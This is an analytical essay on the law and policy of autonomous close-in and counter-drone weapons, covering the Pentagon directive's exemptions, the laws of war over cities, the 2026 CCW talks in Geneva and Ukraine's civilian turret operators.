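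New autonomous weapons normally need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before fielding. Most close-in weapons are exempt. In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted human-supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covered only weapons defending manned installations or the manned platforms that carried them, and the weapons could not select people as targets.

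DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning objects, and extends it in two ways. It now includes "networked" defence, so the weapon no longer has to be on the crewed platform it protects. One operator could therefore supervise mounts on several ships without triggering the senior review. The exemption also covers weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles.

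Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. Their controls must show the operator what the weapon is doing and provide a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The directive sets no maximum number of mounts per operator, but a navy would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear controls if it gave one sailor twelve mounts and a display too crowded to read. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

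### Three guns under the directive

A Phalanx on a crewed ship easily fits the exemption when it fires at missiles. Helicopters and speedboats are harder to classify because they are objects with people in them. The 2012 ban on selecting humans as targets could arguably cover a crewed boat. That reading is less natural under the 2023 wording, because the gun is selecting the boat rather than the people in it.

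If the U.S. Army bought a remote turret like Sky Sentinel, as Serowik recommends, and put it on a bridge with nobody there, the turret would be less clearly exempt from senior review. The exemption for installations covers only those with people in them, and the directive does not specify whether residents of the surrounding city count. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and an operator who confirmed each shot would make the turret semi-autonomous in use. But the 2023 version of the directive exempts such weapons only if they have no autonomous mode, so a turret designed to fire by itself would need the review even if its operators always confirmed each shot.

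That gap between design and use is common. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and forces field them as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. The Kyiv turrets would be an example if their makers and the company that runs them are both right.

The 2012 directive did not exempt guns on uncrewed vessels. Even a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be incapable of choosing new targets on its own if it lost communications. The 2023 version exempts a gun that defends a deployed uncrewed craft if an operator supervises it and it fires at objects rather than people. It does not repeat the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack, which is odd because there is less reason to hurry when nobody is aboard. Kallenborn, an analyst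 who spoke to Breaking Defense, said the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The need for supervision is the main remaining limit. The operator of an uncrewed vessel may be hundreds of kilometres away and unable to disable the gun if an enemy jams the link.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' room for judgement. The deadline fell in early September, so the directive's wording, including the exemptions, may have changed.

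### The duties that apply over a city

The laws of war also cover defensive fire. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, "whether in offence or in defence". Ukraine is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

The duty of distinction requires that attacks be directed only at military targets. A drone full of explosives is a military target, so the difficulty over Kyiv is confirming that the object on camera isn't a Ukrainian helicopter or a civilian aircraft. While civil flights are banned, a radar warning and a glance at the picture may be enough.

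Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. By the rough estimate for falling bullets, a turret firing over a fairly busy district would hit about one person per 400 bursts. If each burst had a one-in-four chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise kill one person on average (both figures are invented), 400 bursts would save about 100 people. But lawyers don't simply compare lives, and they disagree about whether the safety of a country's own civilians counts as military advantage. Destroying a weapon headed for a bridge that the army uses clearly counts. Shooting at a decoy with no warhead achieves much less, but the operator may not be able to tell it from an armed drone.

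Commanders must also take feasible precautions. In a city, these include choosing ammunition and firing arcs that reduce the danger to residents, warning people when there is time, and keeping military equipment away from crowded areas as far as possible. Placing a turret among flats is hard to reconcile with the last precaution, though a city has few other places from which to defend a bridge.

Some of this work can happen in advance. An officer setting the arcs can judge the danger from falling bullets, but cannot know when a friendly aircraft will enter the zone. The Protocol puts the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who need not be the people at the controls. But it also requires someone to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a force had people available and enough time for them to act, yet assigned nobody to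 watch for such mistakes, it would struggle to argue that it had taken every feasible precaution.

### Reviewing a weapon before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A useful review of a turret has to cover its ammunition, its software and the place where it will stand. The same gun may be lawful on a remote airfield but unlawful beside a hospital if its unexploded shells land in the wards.

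Software changes make the review harder. A gun that could recognise only Shaheds may, after an update, also fire at small quadcopters, including friendly ones. After the UN talks of September 2026, France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the questions that still needed work.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) also describes a memorandum meant to shorten the Pentagon's long approval process for counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to an official announcement of what appears to be the same memorandum (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St Kitts Nevis Observer). The services need not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration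 and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Moving a turret from a desert base to a city bridge changes its use, so this exemption should not apply.

Ten days may be plenty for a gun with a few simple rules and extensive test results. For a turret with a new image-recognition network, ten days is enough to read the test report but probably not to ask for better tests.

### What the Red Cross wants

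In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and wanted to restrict their use to situations without civilians present. It also asked for effective human supervision, so that people could intervene and deactivate the weapons in time.

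Close-in weapons at sea meet most of these conditions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", and lists missiles and warships as examples. Such objects are much less likely to be civilian than a bus that soldiers use temporarily. A fast boat near a harbour could fail this test, so a navy following the ICRC's advice would need a person to select boats as targets, even if the gun selected missiles automatically.

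A turret over a city meets the rule on targets but not the aim of keeping civilians out of the area. The demand that operators be able to intervene in time also limits how many mounts each can supervise. The ICRC gives no number of seconds or guns, and at a UN meeting in September 2026 it said its proposed measures were general and set no precise limits on area or duration.

### The text agreed in Geneva

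Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026. Much of the public record consists of UN transcripts made by speech recognition, so speakers' exact words are uncertain.

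An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised the weapons as ones that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Shortly before the group adopted its report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that coverage depends on a weapon's capability, not its purpose or main function. On this reading, a Phalanx is covered even if the ship's captain always keeps it in manual mode.

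The chair also distinguished between a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attack's planners have identified, and a category within which the weapon selects its own targets. An officer who clears turrets to fire at six drones on the screen has chosen a specific group, whereas one who opens a sector to anything fast lets the turrets select the targets. A weapon can fall outside the characterisation when a person chooses the group. But the characterisation depends on what a weapon is capable of, so a turret that can select its own targets would probably fall within it in both cases.

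The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a disagreement about supervision. It concerned a phrase under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout" the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which it considered impossible in air defence because threats arrive within seconds. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but insisted that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

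Singapore's example is sound for a supersonic missile or a grenade fired at a tank, but much weaker for a propeller drone that spends half a minute in range. A rule for all air defence based on the fastest targets would excuse crews from looking even when they have time.

The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also wanted to restore a reference to the number of engagements. Limiting that number would affect staffing more directly than most of the other proposals. If a permission expired after five engagements, for example, someone would have to be on watch to renew it during a raid, though one person could do this for many mounts.

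Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control and allows self-protection within authorised limits. Austria welcomed the common ground but complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may still recommend making the instrument a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear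 negotiating mandate, which it said 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

### Britain and Russia

Britain's published policy is more flexible than the assurance Lord Astor gave in 2014. A 2022 Ministry of Defence paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean real-time supervision or control through settings chosen beforehand. A British Phalanx could therefore run in automatic mode without a person approving each shot, if the ministry considered the settings and circumstances suitable.

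British diplomats took the same position in September 2026, telling the United Nations group that focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life would miss other important controls. This reasonably describes how a warship works, but it makes the policy hard to violate, because almost any staffing level can be "context-appropriate" if the ministry alone judges the context.

Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegation told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations conference that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for preventive limits or bans. Russia also called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose its form. Russia and Britain differ on how welcome new international rules would be, but neither has accepted a set number of guns per operator or ruled out control through settings chosen in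 advance.

### Civilians at the controls

Ukraine's permits for private air defence let companies fire weapons that normally belong to the armed forces. International law does not forbid governments from allowing this, but the arrangement exposes the operators to risks that neither soldiers nor ordinary civilians face.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Shooting down enemy drones very probably counts as direct participation, even from a basement tens of kilometres away. Russia could then lawfully target an operator at the console, subject to the usual duty to avoid excessive harm to others, and the command post would be a military target whoever worked there. A courier who did one shift a month would have a good claim to be protected again at home, though someone who did the job full-time would have a weaker claim.

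ICRC guidance published in 2009 accepts that defending oneself or others against unlawful violence is not direct participation in hostilities. A company might argue that its staff do only this. The argument is reasonable if a drone is heading for a block of flats, but much weaker if it is heading for a bridge that carries army supplies, since Russia could call the bridge a military target. An operator with ten seconds to act often cannot know where a drone is going.

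An enemy can prosecute captured civilians for fighting, but it may not prosecute captured soldiers merely for fighting lawfully. Under Protocol I, a state's armed forces include organised units under a command responsible to that state. The air force controls every decision to fire, which supports treating Ukraine's private groups as such units. Their members would also need to be under military discipline and to distinguish themselves from civilians as the Protocol requires. The use of a commercial contract and of a taxi driver in ordinary clothes suggests that they may not qualify.

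Ukraine would probably be responsible under international law for a mistaken shot, because it authorised the groups and its air force directs their fire. Liability under Ukrainian law is less clear. Public accounts of the scheme identify who orders a shot but not who compensates a resident hit by a stray bullet.

Suppose a controller clears a turret to fire at a group of drones, but the camera shows a helicopter instead. An operator who sees the helicopter and fires anyway carries much of the blame. If the company gave that operator six turrets to watch and two seconds to check each picture, a court would have good reason to examine the company's staffing as well.
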